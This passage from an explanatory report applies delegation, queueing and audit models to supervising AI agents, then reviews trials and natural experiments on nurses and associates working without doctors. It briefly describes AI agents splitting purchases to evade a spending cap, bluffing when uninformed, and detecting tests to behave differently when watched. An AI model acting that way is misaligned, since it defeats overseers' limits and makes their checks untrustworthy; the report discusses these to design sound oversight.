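Ball and Gao studied what happens when the subordinate has to make an effort to learn the facts. An agent that never looked at the visitor forecast would guess 0.7, the midpoint plus its bias. If the bias is small enough, the supervisor should forbid a band of actions around that guess, so that a subordinate who hasn't done the research has to choose an action it likes less. This might help with an AI agent that tends to submit a plausible default, but only if its training gave it some reason to avoid such actions.

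*Prior-Free Delegation* (2026) and *Delegation without Priors* (2026) drop the assumption that the supervisor knows how likely each situation is. In both, a supervisor who wants protection against the worst case may do best by randomizing, for instance by drawing the set of permitted actions by lot. Few employees would accept this, but it would be easy to program for an AI agent.

Kleiner notes in *Optimal delegation* that most of the literature assumes the decision is a single number. AI agents are more likely to break this assumption than any other. A cap on one number is easy to evade when an agent can choose among many kinds of action. For example, an agent that may spend up to $500 per purchase can make two purchases of $400. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, points out that agents assemble courses of action while they run and may combine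 tools in ways nobody foresaw. Foster therefore recommends enforcing the important limits in a small, trusted mechanism outside the agent, such as a budget control that blocks the payment whatever the agent decides.

The manager also needs a decent estimate of the bias. Tomašev and colleagues think that most current agents have no hidden agenda, but that a badly specified objective can still lead them away from what the user wanted. They also cite experiments in which models detected tests and behaved differently during them. An agent's bias in actual use may therefore differ from the bias its developer measured in testing.

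### When the supervisor is too busy to check

In Holmström's model, a limit holds once the supervisor sets it, but under many limits on AI agents, the agent proposes an action and a person approves or rejects it. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explain why this can leave the supervisor with very little control. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A supervisor who has studied the options picks the best one, but one who hasn't approves whatever the subordinate proposes, because overruling it blindly would probably be worse, and this gives the subordinate real authority without any formal authority.

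In their model, the supervisor's expected benefit from each decision, before counting the effort of studying it, is

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

Here E is the chance that the supervisor is informed, e is the chance that the subordinate is informed, B is the benefit of the supervisor's favorite option, and α is the share of B that the supervisor gets on average from the subordinate's favorite.

Suppose a manager has time to study five proposals an hour and each agent makes one. The agents are informed 90% of the time (e = 0.9), and the option they prefer is worth 70% of the best one (α = 0.7). If B = 1, a manager with ten agents studies half of the proposals and gets an average of 0.82 from each. With fifty agents, the manager studies a tenth of them and gets an average of 0.67. The total rises from about 8 to 33, so a manager who cares about total output will take on fifty agents and approve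 most of their proposals without studying them.

That conclusion depends on what a subordinate does when it doesn't know the answer. Aghion and Tirole assume that an uninformed subordinate admits it and recommends doing nothing, since a random project could be disastrous. AI agents may well break this assumption, because current models are prone to overconfidence even when they are wrong, as Tomašev and colleagues note. If the agents bluff in the 10% of cases where they are uninformed, and each bluff the manager misses loses ten times what a good project brings in, the manager with ten agents still nets about 3 an hour, while the manager with fifty loses about 12.

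Aghion and Tirole also see a benefit in overload. Subordinates work harder on proposals when they expect a busy boss to accept them, so a supervisor with a wide span of control has less control but gets more initiative from them. In their model, the best organizations are always overloaded in a sense. This argument probably doesn't apply to AI agents. A coding agent is unlikely to put less work into a change because an engineer will review it, so a company that overloads its engineers gives up control without getting more initiative.

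### Passing only the exceptions upward

*Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000), by the economist Luis Garicano, instead models workers who learn to solve the common problems and pass the rest to a manager who knows more. The manager never looks at routine work, so the number of workers per manager depends only on how many problems each worker passes on and how long each problem takes the manager.

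For example, suppose an agent meets ten problems an hour and can solve nine of them. The tenth goes to the supervisor and takes 4 minutes. The supervisor can handle 15 problems an hour and can therefore oversee 15 agents. If the agents could solve 95% of their problems, each would send the supervisor one problem every two hours, and the supervisor could oversee 30 agents.

This only works if subordinates recognize the problems they can't solve. Suppose the agents still solve just 90% of their problems but notice only half of the ones they get wrong. Each agent also sends one exception every two hours, so the supervisor again appears able to oversee 30. But those 30 agents make 15 unreported mistakes an hour. The supervisor can't tell whether an agent has become more competent or less aware of its mistakes.

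An employer can reduce this dependence by having something other than the agent decide what counts as an exception. Alibaba did so in the customer service system described in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026). The AI system handled only standardized problems, separate monitoring software flagged chats that seemed likely to fail, and human workers then took over those chats. The monitoring software can also miss exceptions, but not necessarily the same ones the AI system would miss.

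### Fan-out

Garicano's supervisor handles exceptions that arrive at some rate. Robotics researchers start instead from two durations. Neglect time is how long a machine can work usefully before it needs attention, and interaction time is how long the supervisor needs to deal with it. In the early 2000s, Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, used measures like these to estimate fan-out, the number of machines one person can keep working at once.

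Suppose an agent works for 18 minutes (its neglect time) and then needs 2 minutes of help (its interaction time). While it works, the supervisor can help 18 ÷ 2 = 9 other agents. Fan-out, the number of agents one person can supervise, is therefore neglect time divided by interaction time, plus one for the first agent, or 10 in this example.

Fan-out is sensitive to both times. If the supervisor needs an extra minute to remember what each agent was doing, interaction time rises to 3 minutes and fan-out falls from 10 to 7. If the employer instead requires approval before every file deletion, and this interrupts each agent every 4 minutes, fan-out falls from 10 to 3. Tightening the delegation boundary therefore lowers the number of agents one person can run, even when that isn't the intent.

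The formula gives an upper limit, and people in experiments with several robots usually manage fewer. Neglect time is also harder to judge for AI agents, because it covers only *useful* work. A robot that needs attention often stops or gets stuck, which is easy to see, but an AI agent that has misunderstood its task may keep producing code for another hour. If an agent asks for help every 18 minutes but typically goes wrong after 10, its true neglect time is 10 minutes and its fan-out is 6.

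### Random requests

Fan-out also assumes that requests arrive in perfect rotation, but real requests come in clumps. Factory planners had the same problem with mechanics who each looked after a row of machines, and they solved it with a finite-source queue. In this kind of queue, requests come from a fixed group of machines or agents, and one that is already waiting for help cannot make another request.

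Keep the averages of 18 and 2 minutes but make both times random, with exponential distributions. An agent is then equally likely to need help in the next minute however long it has been working, and most requests are short while a few are long. For N agents, the chance that nobody needs help is 1 divided by the sum

1 + N(2/18) + N(N − 1)(2/18)² + …

and so on, until all N agents are waiting. For ten agents the sum is 5.95, so the supervisor is idle 17% of the time and busy 83% of it.

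A supervisor who is busy 83% of the time and takes 2 minutes per request completes one every 2.4 minutes on average, so each of the ten agents gets help once every 24 minutes. The agent works for 18 of those minutes and gets help for 2, which leaves an average wait of about 4 minutes.

| Agents | Supervisor busy | Average wait for attention | Agents working at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% | 1 minute | 4.3 |
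| 10 | 83% | 4 minutes | 7.5 |
| 15 | 98% | 11 minutes | 8.8 |
| 20 | 99.9% | 20 minutes | 9.0 |

Going from five agents to ten adds about three working agents and quadruples the wait. Going from ten to 20 adds one and a half more, and each agent then waits 20 minutes for 2 minutes of help. The number of working agents (last column) can't exceed 9, however many agents are added, because the supervisor can answer only 30 requests an hour.

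The table doesn't show which number of agents is best. If idle agents cost almost nothing, fifteen might be sensible. However, the model fixes the supervisor's handling time at 2 minutes per request, even with eight others waiting, when most people would start to hurry.

Waiting also matters more when an action can be undone only for a short time. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, compares the average wait with the time in which someone can still undo the action. If the wait is longer, human oversight of that action doesn't work, even though a human is formally in charge. Suppose a bank lets customers cancel a payment within 3 minutes. A supervisor with five agents would usually answer in time, but one with ten usually would not. When the average wait is too long, *SARC* requires the system to refuse the action by default. The employer can also add supervisors or have the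 agents escalate less often.

### When many agents ask at once

The queue model assumes that agents need help independently of one another. This is the assumption AI agents are most likely to violate, because one person's agents are often copies of the same model, working on the same code and using the same outside services. If a shared password expires, they all stop within minutes. Driverless cars can also stop together when a power cut turns off the traffic lights.

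If all ten agents ask at the same moment, the first gets help immediately, the second waits 2 minutes and the last waits 18. The average wait is 9 minutes, more than double the average for independent requests. Five agents that all ask together wait an average of 4 minutes, as long as ten that ask independently.

Daily averages hide the effect of a shared failure. Ten agents make about 200 requests in an eight-hour day, so a failure that causes one extra request from each agent adds only 5% to the total. A manager who sets the ratio from the average workload will barely notice those ten requests, although they may be the most urgent of the day.

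A shared cause can also gradually make all the agents need help more often. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) simulates a software team whose agents all escalate more often as technical debt (shortcuts and untidy code that make later changes harder) builds up. If a deteriorating codebase cut the average neglect time of all ten agents from 18 minutes to 9, the average wait would rise from 4 minutes to 9, and fewer than half of the agents would be working at any moment. The supervisor would be busy 99% of the time, up from 83%, and might assume the increase was temporary.

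One advantage of correlated requests is that a single answer may settle all of them. If the software groups the ten requests and shows that they come from one expired password, the supervisor can fix the problem in 2 minutes. But a wrong answer would then go to all ten agents too.

### Which question to answer first

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) proves that no urgency score based on one agent's situation alone is always optimal for deciding which question a supervisor should answer first. In the paper's model, several agents share one person, who answers at most one question at a time. An agent that lacks a piece of information can ask for it, search old records for it, or work on other parts of the task.

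In their example, task A is four times as urgent as task B. The records have a 75% chance of containing A's answer but only a 10% chance of containing B's. With just these two tasks, the person should answer A first. Then a third, less urgent task C arrives, and only the person can answer its question. The person should now answer B first, even though nothing about A or B has changed, because A's answer will probably turn up in the records in the meantime, which frees the person to deal with C.

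Answering A first in the second case raises the expected cost by only about 4%. Better coordination can matter more when it also covers when agents should ask. Wang and colleagues designed a policy that estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its average cost was 18% to 31% lower than that of three common rules for when to ask.

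They also found that an agent with other work to do should often ask sooner, because the answer can arrive while it works. In one case, adding a single piece of unrelated work raised the chance that the person had to answer from 50% to 75%, and asking this often was the cheapest way to run the task. An employer who judges agents by how rarely they ask would therefore reward the wrong behavior.

The model assumes that whatever an agent finds in the records is correct. But an AI agent may find last year's specification, mistake it for the current one and never ask. The assumption makes searching look more reliable than it is, so real agents should probably ask somewhat more often than is optimal in the model.

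### Auditing a sample

A supervisor can avoid the queue by letting agents act and checking some of their work afterwards. Suppose the supervisor audits a random 5% of actions and recognizes every fault in them. If the agents have made 20 independent faults, the audit has a 64% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.95^20). If they have made only one, the chance is 5%.

So a small audit is fairly good at showing that agents repeatedly make mistakes, but nearly useless for stopping a particular mistake. Even with 20 faults, the audit finds only one on average, and the other 19 remain unless the supervisor looks for more. A 95% chance of catching at least one of the 20 requires auditing 14% of actions. If there is only one fault, the same chance of catching it requires auditing 95%.

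These figures also depend on the auditor. A reviewer who recognizes only 60% of the faults in the actions they audit is in effect auditing 3% of actions, which lowers the 64% to 46%.

It usually makes sense to concentrate review on irreversible actions rather than spread the same effort evenly. If a group of agents performs 5,000 actions a day, 100 of them irreversible, a 5% random audit covers 250 actions. With the same 250 reviews, the supervisor could check all 100 irreversible actions before they happen and a random 150 of the other 4,900. The chance of catching any one reversible fault would then fall from 5% to about 3%.

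The calculation is based on independent faults, and copies of one model may again break that assumption, making random audits either more or less effective than calculated. A flaw that all the agents share may produce hundreds of similar faults, which a random audit will find quickly. But a shared flaw may also appear only in one rare situation and affect every agent on the same afternoon, a week before the next audit. Random audits also depend on agents behaving the same whether or not anyone is checking. Drawing the sample after the work is done protects against agents that would behave differently, because they cannot know in advance which actions will be checked. A fixed rule, such as auditing every payment above $1,000, does not provide this protection.

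### Ray's model of team size

Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, asks how many agents an organization should use when it can't see each one's effort. The organization sees only a noisy measure of the team's total output and rewards every agent based on that measure. The agents dislike risk, so the noisier the measure, the more reward it takes to motivate them. Ray assumes that noise grows faster than the team does, so beyond a certain size, the harm an extra agent does to everyone's incentives outweighs its output.

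The best team size n solves

n × G′(n) − G(n) = 1 / (r × c × σ²)

where G(n) describes how noise grows with the team and G′(n) is its slope, r is the agents' dislike of risk, c is their cost of effort and σ² is the basic level of noise. If noise grows with the square of team size, so that G(n) = n², the left side is simply n². When r × c × σ² is 0.01, the best team has ten agents. If measurement becomes four times as noisy, the best team has five. The best strength of reward doesn't change at all, so the organization should respond to poor measurement by using fewer agents rather than by changing how it rewards them.

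Ray then adds a supervisor who can reduce the noise at a cost. In the same example, a supervisor who can monitor at half the cost should have a team twice as large. Ray also finds that the best supervisors should oversee the best agents, contrary to the instinct to assign them to the weakest. The supervisor in the model is an AI agent that responds to rewards, so the model is of little use for estimating how many agents a tired human can follow.

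AI agents may break several of Ray's assumptions. Companies don't pay coding agents bonuses, and it isn't clear that the agents dislike risk in the way the equations require. Ray suggests reading r as a preference for safety, or as an agent's need to avoid running out of computing budget. If r is a preference for safety, the model oddly implies that an organization that puts more weight on safety uses a smaller team and also spends less on monitoring it. Ray acknowledges that the model treats all agents as identical and leaves out explicit safety constraints.

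The result also depends heavily on how noise grows. If it grew only in proportion to the number of agents, the left side of the equation would be zero for every team size, and adding another agent would always be worthwhile. Ray assumes it grows faster than that, reasoning that larger groups of self-learning agents are harder to evaluate, but doesn't measure the growth. A company could measure it by checking whether its estimates of what agents have achieved become less accurate as it adds agents.

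## Trials and natural experiments on letting subordinates act alone

A model of delegation takes the subordinate's error rate as an input, and the best measurements of that rate come from medicine. Nurses in many countries have taken over work from doctors, and hospitals record what happens to the patients.

A legislature considering whether to loosen a delegation boundary wants to know whether nurses do worse without a doctor's supervision. Most of the good studies don't answer this, because they compare nurses with doctors. Nurses could do slightly worse than doctors with or without supervision, or could do just as well only because a doctor is nearby.

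### Randomized trials

*Nurses as substitutes for doctors in primary care* (Laurant, van der Biezen and colleagues, 2018) pooled 18 randomized trials in which nurses did the work of primary care doctors. The work ranged from urgent same-day appointments to years of follow-up for diabetes. All but one trial took place in rich countries.

Eight of the trials, with 36,529 patients, counted deaths. About 6.3 per 1,000 patients died under doctors' care and 4.8 per 1,000 under nurses' care. The 95% confidence interval runs from 43% fewer deaths with nurses to 3% more. Nurses' patients had slightly lower blood pressure and were slightly more satisfied. Their consultations lasted 39% longer on average, and they made 19% more return visits.

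Laurant and colleagues estimated that deaths were 23% lower when nurses took the place of doctors, but they rated the certainty of this evidence as low. When they left out one trial, a British study of telephone advice, the estimated reduction grew to 44%. It is hard to believe that replacing doctors with nurses nearly halves mortality, so the estimate probably changed this much because there were few deaths, among very different kinds of patients.

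Individually, most of the trials were also far too small to provide useful evidence about deaths. Suppose a trial assigns 1,000 patients to doctors and 1,000 to nurses, and that nurses' care raises deaths from 6 per 1,000 to 9. The trial has only about a 12% chance of detecting a statistically significant difference. For an 80% chance, it would need about 13,000 patients in each group. A result of "no significant difference" in deaths from a trial of 2,000 patients is weak evidence that the death rates are equal, because the trial would probably have produced the same result if nurses' care had raised deaths by half.

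The economists Chan and Chen (2022) point out in *The Productivity of Professions* that some of these trials compared fewer than ten doctors with fewer than ten nurses. A trial with five nurses mostly measures how those five nurses perform, however many patients each of them sees. For this reason, Laurant and colleagues ask future researchers to recruit more clinicians rather than more patients. They also ask for longer follow-up. The trials ranged from two weeks to four years and averaged 14 months, and poorly managed diabetes can take much longer than that to do serious damage.

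In a South African HIV trial, treatment failed for 48% of the nurses' patients and 44% of the doctors', a difference that could be due to chance. The confidence interval ran from a failure rate about a tenth lower with nurses to one a third higher. Whether that counts as "equal" depends on how large a difference the health service would tolerate, and someone should decide that before the trial starts.

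The nurses in many of these trials weren't acting entirely alone, because they could ask a doctor for advice. In a Spanish trial, nurses settled 86% of consultations without referring the patient to a doctor, not counting the referrals that their protocol required. In four trials, including that one, the nurses had protocols or decision software that the doctors did not. The results are therefore decent evidence for letting nurses act when they have written limits and someone to call, but much weaker evidence for letting them act with neither.

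Cochrane's equivalent review for hospitals, *What are the effects of hospital care delivered by a nurse*, appeared in February 2026. It covers 82 trials and 28,041 patients, and finds that replacing doctors with nurses probably makes little or no difference to deaths. The average trial had about 340 patients, and the smallest had seven. The reviewers also compared trials by how much responsibility the nurses had and found no difference in any outcome. This comparison is the closest the trials come to testing supervision, but nobody randomized the level of responsibility, and hospitals may well have given nurses more responsibility where the patients were easier to treat. Joan Carles March, a public health professor quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, thought the review's methods were solid but advised interpreting it cautiously, partly because of its heterogeneity.

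There is much less evidence for surgery. *Assessing the impact of anaesthetic and surgical task-shifting globally* (Bognini, Oko and colleagues, 2023) found 40 studies of operations or anesthetics by people with less training than usual, and only one was a randomized trial. In that trial, in Sierra Leone, associate clinicians (health workers who are not doctors but have three years of surgical training) repaired 115 groin hernias without supervision, and doctors who were not specialist surgeons repaired 114. A year later, the hernia had come back in 0.9% of the clinicians' patients (about one person) and 6.9% of the doctors' patients (about eight). The clinicians routinely repaired hernias in their jobs, and that experience may matter more than a medical degree for a common operation.

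Bognini and colleagues conclude that non-specialists appear able to perform common, simple operations safely. However, they rated 30 of the 39 non-randomized studies as having a serious or critical risk of bias, and the five studies of anesthesia had conflicting results.

### Nurse practitioners in veterans' emergency departments

In December 2016, the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), the US government's health system for military veterans, gave its nurse practitioners full practice authority, even in states whose own laws required a supervising physician. Chan and Chen studied 1.1 million daytime visits to 44 VHA emergency departments between January 2017 and January 2020. The visits involved 1,348 physicians and 156 nurse practitioners.

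Chan and Chen used the staff roster as an instrumental variable because nobody assigned these patients at random. The departments set their rosters months ahead, and the number of nurse practitioners on duty varied from day to day: none on 38% of days, one on 47% and two on 11%. Chan and Chen compared patients who came to the same department in the same season and year, on the same weekday and at the same hour. For these patients, it was close to chance whether a second nurse practitioner was working.

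To illustrate the estimate with made-up numbers, suppose one more nurse practitioner on duty means that 20 more patients in every 100 see a nurse practitioner instead of a physician, and that the average stay across all 100 rises by 2%. Only those 20 patients had a different kind of clinician, so their average stay must have risen by about 10% (2% ÷ 0.2).

The actual estimates were these:

| Outcome | Effect of seeing a nurse practitioner | In absolute terms |
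|---|---|---|
| Length of stay | 11% longer | 18 minutes |
| Cost of the visit | 7% higher | $66 |
| Preventable hospitalization within 30 days | 20% higher | 2.5 more per 1,000 visits |
| Death within 30 days | No significant effect | Between 3.4 fewer and 1.1 more per 1,000 visits |

A preventable hospitalization is an admission for a condition that good outpatient care can usually control. The 20% increase amounts to one extra hospitalization for every 400 visits. The mortality result is again null but inconclusive. About 12 in 1,000 of these patients died within 30 days, so the interval runs from a drop of more than a quarter to a rise of about 9%.

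Days with more nurse practitioners did not seem to differ in other ways. Chan and Chen found that patients were about equally ill on those days and that the physicians on duty had similar records. To check whether nurse practitioners slowed the physicians down by asking for help, they looked at physicians' patients who arrived between 5 and 8 a.m., before the nurse practitioners' shifts usually began, and were still there when those shifts started. These patients fared no differently on days when nurse practitioners came in.

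The nurse practitioners sought help elsewhere. They were 11% more likely than physicians to request a formal consultation, typically from a specialist outside the department, 8% more likely to order a CT scan and 7% more likely to order an X-ray. They also prescribed fewer opioids and more antibiotics, as a clinician less sure of the diagnosis probably should. Wrongly prescribing opioids does more harm than wrongly withholding them, and the reverse is true of antibiotics. Their patients still came back with infections more often than the physicians' patients, and developed opioid addiction about as often. So these nurse practitioners still escalated cases when supervision was no longer required, and doing so probably accounts for some of the extra 18 minutes.

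### Why the raw records pointed the other way

Judged by averages alone, VHA nurse practitioners appeared faster, cheaper and safer than physicians. Their patients stayed 120 minutes, compared with 175 for physicians' patients. Their visits cost $813 instead of $978, and 0.8% of their patients had a preventable hospitalization instead of 1.4%.

The departments had been sending the healthier patients to nurse practitioners. Those patients were almost two years younger on average, had fewer chronic illnesses and had spent less time in hospital over the previous year.

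Adjusting for such differences is the usual remedy, but here it removed only part of the bias. For patients at the same department and time, visits to nurse practitioners cost 30% less. After Chan and Chen also adjusted for age, chronic illnesses, vital signs, earlier hospital use and diagnosis, the visits still cost 10% less. The staff who assigned patients had probably also considered signs of illness that nobody recorded. In the roster-based estimate, visits to nurse practitioners cost 7% more, and this figure hardly changed whichever of 256 combinations of patient characteristics Chan and Chen adjusted for. Such stability is expected if the roster is unrelated to which patients turn up.

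Judging subordinates by their track record carries the same risk. Sensible supervisors give subordinates the easier work, so the subordinates' results look good. If a supervisor then loosens the boundary because of those results, the subordinates start to get harder cases, and their record provides very little evidence of how well they will handle them.

### Hard cases and individual skill

The gaps in time and money were smaller for simpler cases. Nurse practitioners raised the cost of a visit by 7% for patients in the second-simplest quarter, by 12% in the most complex quarter and by 25% for the most severe 5% of cases. In that last group, they roughly doubled the length of stay and raised the chance of admission by 26 percentage points. Some estimates for single diagnoses are too noisy to use. For heart attacks, the estimated increase in the chance of admission is 123 percentage points,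 which is impossible.

Preventable hospitalizations followed the opposite pattern. Nurse practitioners raised them among simpler cases, had no significant effect in the most complex quarter of cases, and lowered them by 3 percentage points among the most severe. Chan and Chen suggest that nurse practitioners made up for lower skill on hard cases by ordering more care and admitting more patients. Admitted patients are also less likely to be sent home too early.

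Following the common advice to give subordinates the simple cases would reduce the VHA's net cost of using nurse practitioners, but those cases were also the ones with more preventable hospitalizations. Chan and Chen estimate that if nurse practitioners treated a quarter of all VHA emergency patients, the extra care would cost $197 million a year, with an interval from a saving of $16 million to a cost of $411 million. Savings on wages would reduce the estimate to $129 million, assuming that one nurse practitioner can replace one physician. If nurse practitioners treated the least complex quarter instead, the net cost would be $29 million. One possible reason for the preventable hospitalizations is that clinicians can slow down and call someone when they recognize a hard case, but may not know to do so when a dangerous case looks simple.

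Costs varied much more within each profession than between the two. Chan and Chen ranked clinicians by the total cost of their cases, including any admission and any preventable hospitalization afterwards. A physician one standard deviation costlier than average raised the cost of a case by 21%, and a similarly costly nurse practitioner raised it by 22%. The average gap between the professions was only about 7%. A randomly chosen nurse practitioner would be less costly than a randomly chosen physician up to 38% of the time.

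A license is therefore a crude guide to who should work alone, and it looks better to decide person by person and task by task, as medical training does. But good clinicians are hard to identify. Within each profession, the VHA neither paid more to clinicians whose care cost less nor gave them sicker patients, and age, sex and place of birth did not predict which clinicians these were. When clinicians had seen about 108 more patients with the same diagnosis, the gap in length of stay was about half as large, but the gap in preventable hospitalizations did not shrink.

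### What the nursing organizations objected to

Nursing organizations objected to the study. *Organizations Take Issue with Data Regarding Nurse Practitioner Care in the ED* (Brooks, 2023) quotes Wesley Davis, then president of the American Academy of Emergency Nurse Practitioners, who said that the study used a small sample from a single work setting, defined full practice authority inaccurately, had not been peer reviewed and drew conclusions that its own unadjusted data did not support. The American Association of Nurse Practitioners added that 156 people could not represent all the nurse practitioners who work in emergency departments.

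The assignment of healthier patients distorts the unadjusted figures, so the point about unadjusted data is backwards. The sample covered 44 emergency departments, not the single one Brooks describes. The paper's December 2025 revision adds a wider sample of 110 departments and 491 nurse practitioners, with similar results.

The objection about the setting is stronger. Emergency patients are sicker than those in an ordinary clinic, 91% of these patients were men, and the VHA had just changed its policy when the data began. Chan and Chen say the gap may be specific to emergency care.

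The American Medical Association, which represents physicians, cited Chan and Chen's study in support of physician-led teams. It noted that physicians complete 10,000 to 16,000 hours of clinical training, compared with 500 to 720 for nurse practitioners. But the study compared unsupervised nurse practitioners only with physicians, not with supervised nurse practitioners, so it can't show that supervision would have closed the gap or that the 2016 policy opened it. Showing either would require following the same nurse practitioners before and after the change, with equally sick patients.

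A study by Janet Currie and Zhang (2025) provides part of the missing comparison. According to Chan and Chen, it found that nurse practitioners and physician assistants in VHA primary care may do no worse than physicians. Its data run from January 2005 to February 2017, when most of these practitioners had to work under a physician's supervision or oversight. Supervision could explain why the two studies' results differ, but easier cases could explain it just as well, because the supervised group worked in primary care and the unsupervised group in emergency departments.

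### More patients seen, or better care for each

Changing a state's law affects both how many people get care and how good it is. Suppose 1,000 people in a county need treatment for high blood pressure. Physicians treat 95% of their patients correctly and nurse practitioners 92%. Under the old law, 800 people can get an appointment, all with physicians, and 760 of them get the right treatment. The new law lets more nurse practitioners open clinics, so 900 people get an appointment, 300 of them with a nurse practitioner. Of those 900, 846 get the right treatment.

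Quality per patient has fallen from 95% to 94%, but 86 more people are getting proper care. A study like Chan and Chen's would correctly find that nurse practitioners do worse, even though a study of the whole county would also be correct in finding that the new law helped.

Studies of state laws measure this combined effect, and the better-known ones are mostly favorable. Traczynski and Udalova (2018) found that people used more care after their state let nurse practitioners work independently, and found some evidence that the quality of care improved. Alexander and Schnell (2019) found better access to mental health care and better outcomes under laws that let nurse practitioners prescribe on their own authority. Chan and Chen, who summarize both, call the wider literature "varied and somewhat mixed". Stange (2014), for instance, found that a larger supply of nurse practitioners had minimal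 effects on access and prices, though it may have moderately increased the use of primary care.

States often loosen their laws a little at a time, which leaves such studies without a clean "before" and "after". To avoid this problem, Fitzpatrick, Duffy and colleagues (2026), in *Variations in Nurse Practitioner full practice authority in the United States*, traced the legal history of every state and kept those that had made one sharp change, with no other major change in the four years before or the two years after. Seven states qualified. Privacy rules and small samples in the federal health survey they used reduced these to three for the final analysis: Connecticut, Maryland and Minnesota.

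The results are much weaker than the paper's highlights, which state that full practice authority "boosts access, utilization, and patient outcomes". Visits to nurse practitioners for primary care rose by about 2.7% in the simplest model, which is significant only by a lenient standard. Once Fitzpatrick and colleagues accounted for differences between counties, the rise was about 1%, with an interval from a fall of about 2.5% to a rise of about 4.5%. The total number of emergency visits did not change significantly. People in the three states were slightly more likely to report managing daily activities well, and also very slightly more likely to report managing them badly. These results don't show that the laws failed, but even a carefully designed study can establish little from three states.

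Comparing states at a single point in time is easier but less convincing. *Variation in Patient Outcomes Across Nurse Practitioner Scope of Practice Levels* (Li, Tahashilder and colleagues, 2025) used 2019 Medicare claims for about 1.8 million hospital patients with any of six common conditions. Patients in states that gave nurse practitioners full practice authority immediately had 11% lower odds of readmission but 11% higher odds of dying in the hospital than patients in the most restrictive states. Patients in states that required a transition period first also had lower odds of readmission, and about the same odds of dying in the hospital as in the most restrictive states.

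Li and colleagues see this as support for a transition period. If the finding held up, it would mean that some supervised practice before independence prevents deaths. But states that grant authority immediately differ from the others in many ways, including how far people live from a hospital and how ill they are when they arrive. There are also only about 50 states to compare, so the huge number of patients makes the estimates look more certain than they are. Most of these patients were in the hospital for conditions such as strokes and hip fractures, where a law on nurse practitioners' independence probably has little effect on survival.

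*Impact of Nurse Practitioner Practice Regulations on Rural Population Health Outcomes* (Ortiz, Hofler and colleagues, 2018) compared 77 rural clinics staffed almost entirely by nurse practitioners, 45 in states with "reduced" practice and 32 in states with "restricted" practice. It found no significant difference in five patient outcomes and reported "strong indications" that expanding scope does not reduce quality, but a null result from such a small study is weak support for that conclusion. None of the states, which included Alabama and Georgia, had full practice authority, so the study can't show what happens when nurse practitioners work without any required physician involvement.

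### Nurse anesthetists after the opt-outs

State opt-outs from physician supervision of nurse anesthetists do not seem to have led to more operations. An increase would be expected if loosening a rule helps mainly by getting more people treated. Schneider and colleagues compared hospitals in opt-out states with hospitals elsewhere from 1998 to 2011. After an opt-out, the average hospital performed about 40 more inpatient operations a year, a 1.8% rise that was well within the range of chance. In some of their models, outpatient surgery fell. Two earlier studies by Sun and colleagues, one of emergency conditions such as appendicitis and hip fracture and one of Medicare patients' use of anesthesia, also found no significant effect on access.

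Schneider and colleagues found that the average surgical stay cost $1,815 (about 8.7%) more in opt-out states. This difference is hard to attribute to the anesthetic, and seems more likely to come from something else that made hospitals in those states more expensive. Pay for the person giving the anesthetic is a small part of the bill for a hospital stay, so an increase that large would require many more complications or longer stays, and the Medicare analysis they cite found no rise in complications.

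Studies that directly compare the two kinds of anesthetist have not settled the matter. In *Modelling the economic constraints and consequences of anaesthesia associate expansion*, Hanmer, Tsai and colleagues (2024) describe the American research as contradictory. Some studies found more deaths when no anesthesiologist directed the case, and others found no difference. Hanmer and colleagues think the true effect is almost impossible to find because it is so hard to adjust for how ill the patients were. Chan and Chen's roster method could in principle avoid this problem, but only in hospitals where chance decides who gives the anesthetic.

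The simplest explanation for the lack of change after opt-outs is that little changed in the operating room, because state law, hospital policy or the surgeon's preferences could still keep a physician involved. A study of opt-outs therefore measures the effect of changing the rules, and provides little evidence about supervision itself unless someone also records how many anesthetics nurses gave alone.

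### The Leng Review in England

In 2025, England tightened its limits on physician associates and anaesthesia associates, graduates who train for about two years and then do part of a doctor's work under supervision. By then the National Health Service (NHS) had more than 3,500 physician associates and about 100 anaesthesia associates, and it planned to have 2,000 anaesthesia associates by 2036–37.

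Many doctors objected. According to Hanmer and colleagues, members of the Royal College of Anaesthetists called an extraordinary meeting in October 2023 and voted for a pause in recruiting anaesthesia associates, clearer rules on who supervises whom, and a duty to tell patients that an associate is not a doctor. There had also been deaths, including that of a 30-year-old woman in 2022 from a blood clot that a physician associate at her family doctor's practice had missed at two appointments. Her family said she had believed she was seeing a doctor.

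In November 2024 the government asked Gillian Leng, president of the Royal Society of Medicine, to review both roles. Leng reported in July 2025 that research on their safety and effectiveness was limited, mostly of low quality and mixed in its results. Because the evidence was weak, Leng also relied on surveys, interviews and visits. Associates and doctors disagreed sharply about which tasks associates should do. Leng concluded that the roles should change but saw no convincing reason to abolish them.

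The government accepted all 18 recommendations of the Leng review. The most important one for delegation is that physician associates should see "undifferentiated" patients, whose problems nobody has yet diagnosed or sorted by urgency, only under clearly defined national protocols. Newly qualified associates should work in a hospital for at least two years before moving to a family doctor's practice or a mental health service. Each associate should have a named doctor as supervisor. Anaesthesia associates should keep to the interim scope of practice set by the Royal College of Anaesthetists. Leng also wanted new titles, "physician assistant" and "physician assistant in anaesthesia", so that patients would not mistake associates for doctors.

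Under the rule on undifferentiated patients, what an associate may do depends on whether the patient's problem has already been identified, not on how difficult the treatment is. An associate may follow up a patient with known asthma, but should not normally be the first person to assess someone with a sore calf and shortness of breath. The rule is consistent with the VHA study, in which nurse practitioners' extra preventable hospitalizations came from cases that looked simple. This support is only indirect, because nurse practitioners train differently from associates and the study did not test such a rule.

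Leng's choice is defensible even without good evidence, because a patient may die if an associate misses a blood clot, while waiting for a doctor usually costs the patient only time. But this reasoning holds only if a doctor is available. In a district with no doctor within reach, the same rule could leave the patient with nobody to treat them.

Tighter limits also weaken the financial case for the roles. The Royal College had endorsed having one senior doctor supervise two anaesthesia associates in two operating rooms. Hanmer and colleagues calculated that this saves money only if each associate earns less than half the supervisor's salary, which could mean less than £40,000 a year. Hospitals were advertising salaries well above that, and paying even students up to £48,472. To save money, the NHS would have to pay associates less, let them work more independently or have each doctor supervise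 three or more.

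## Patient records on how many are supervised and how closely

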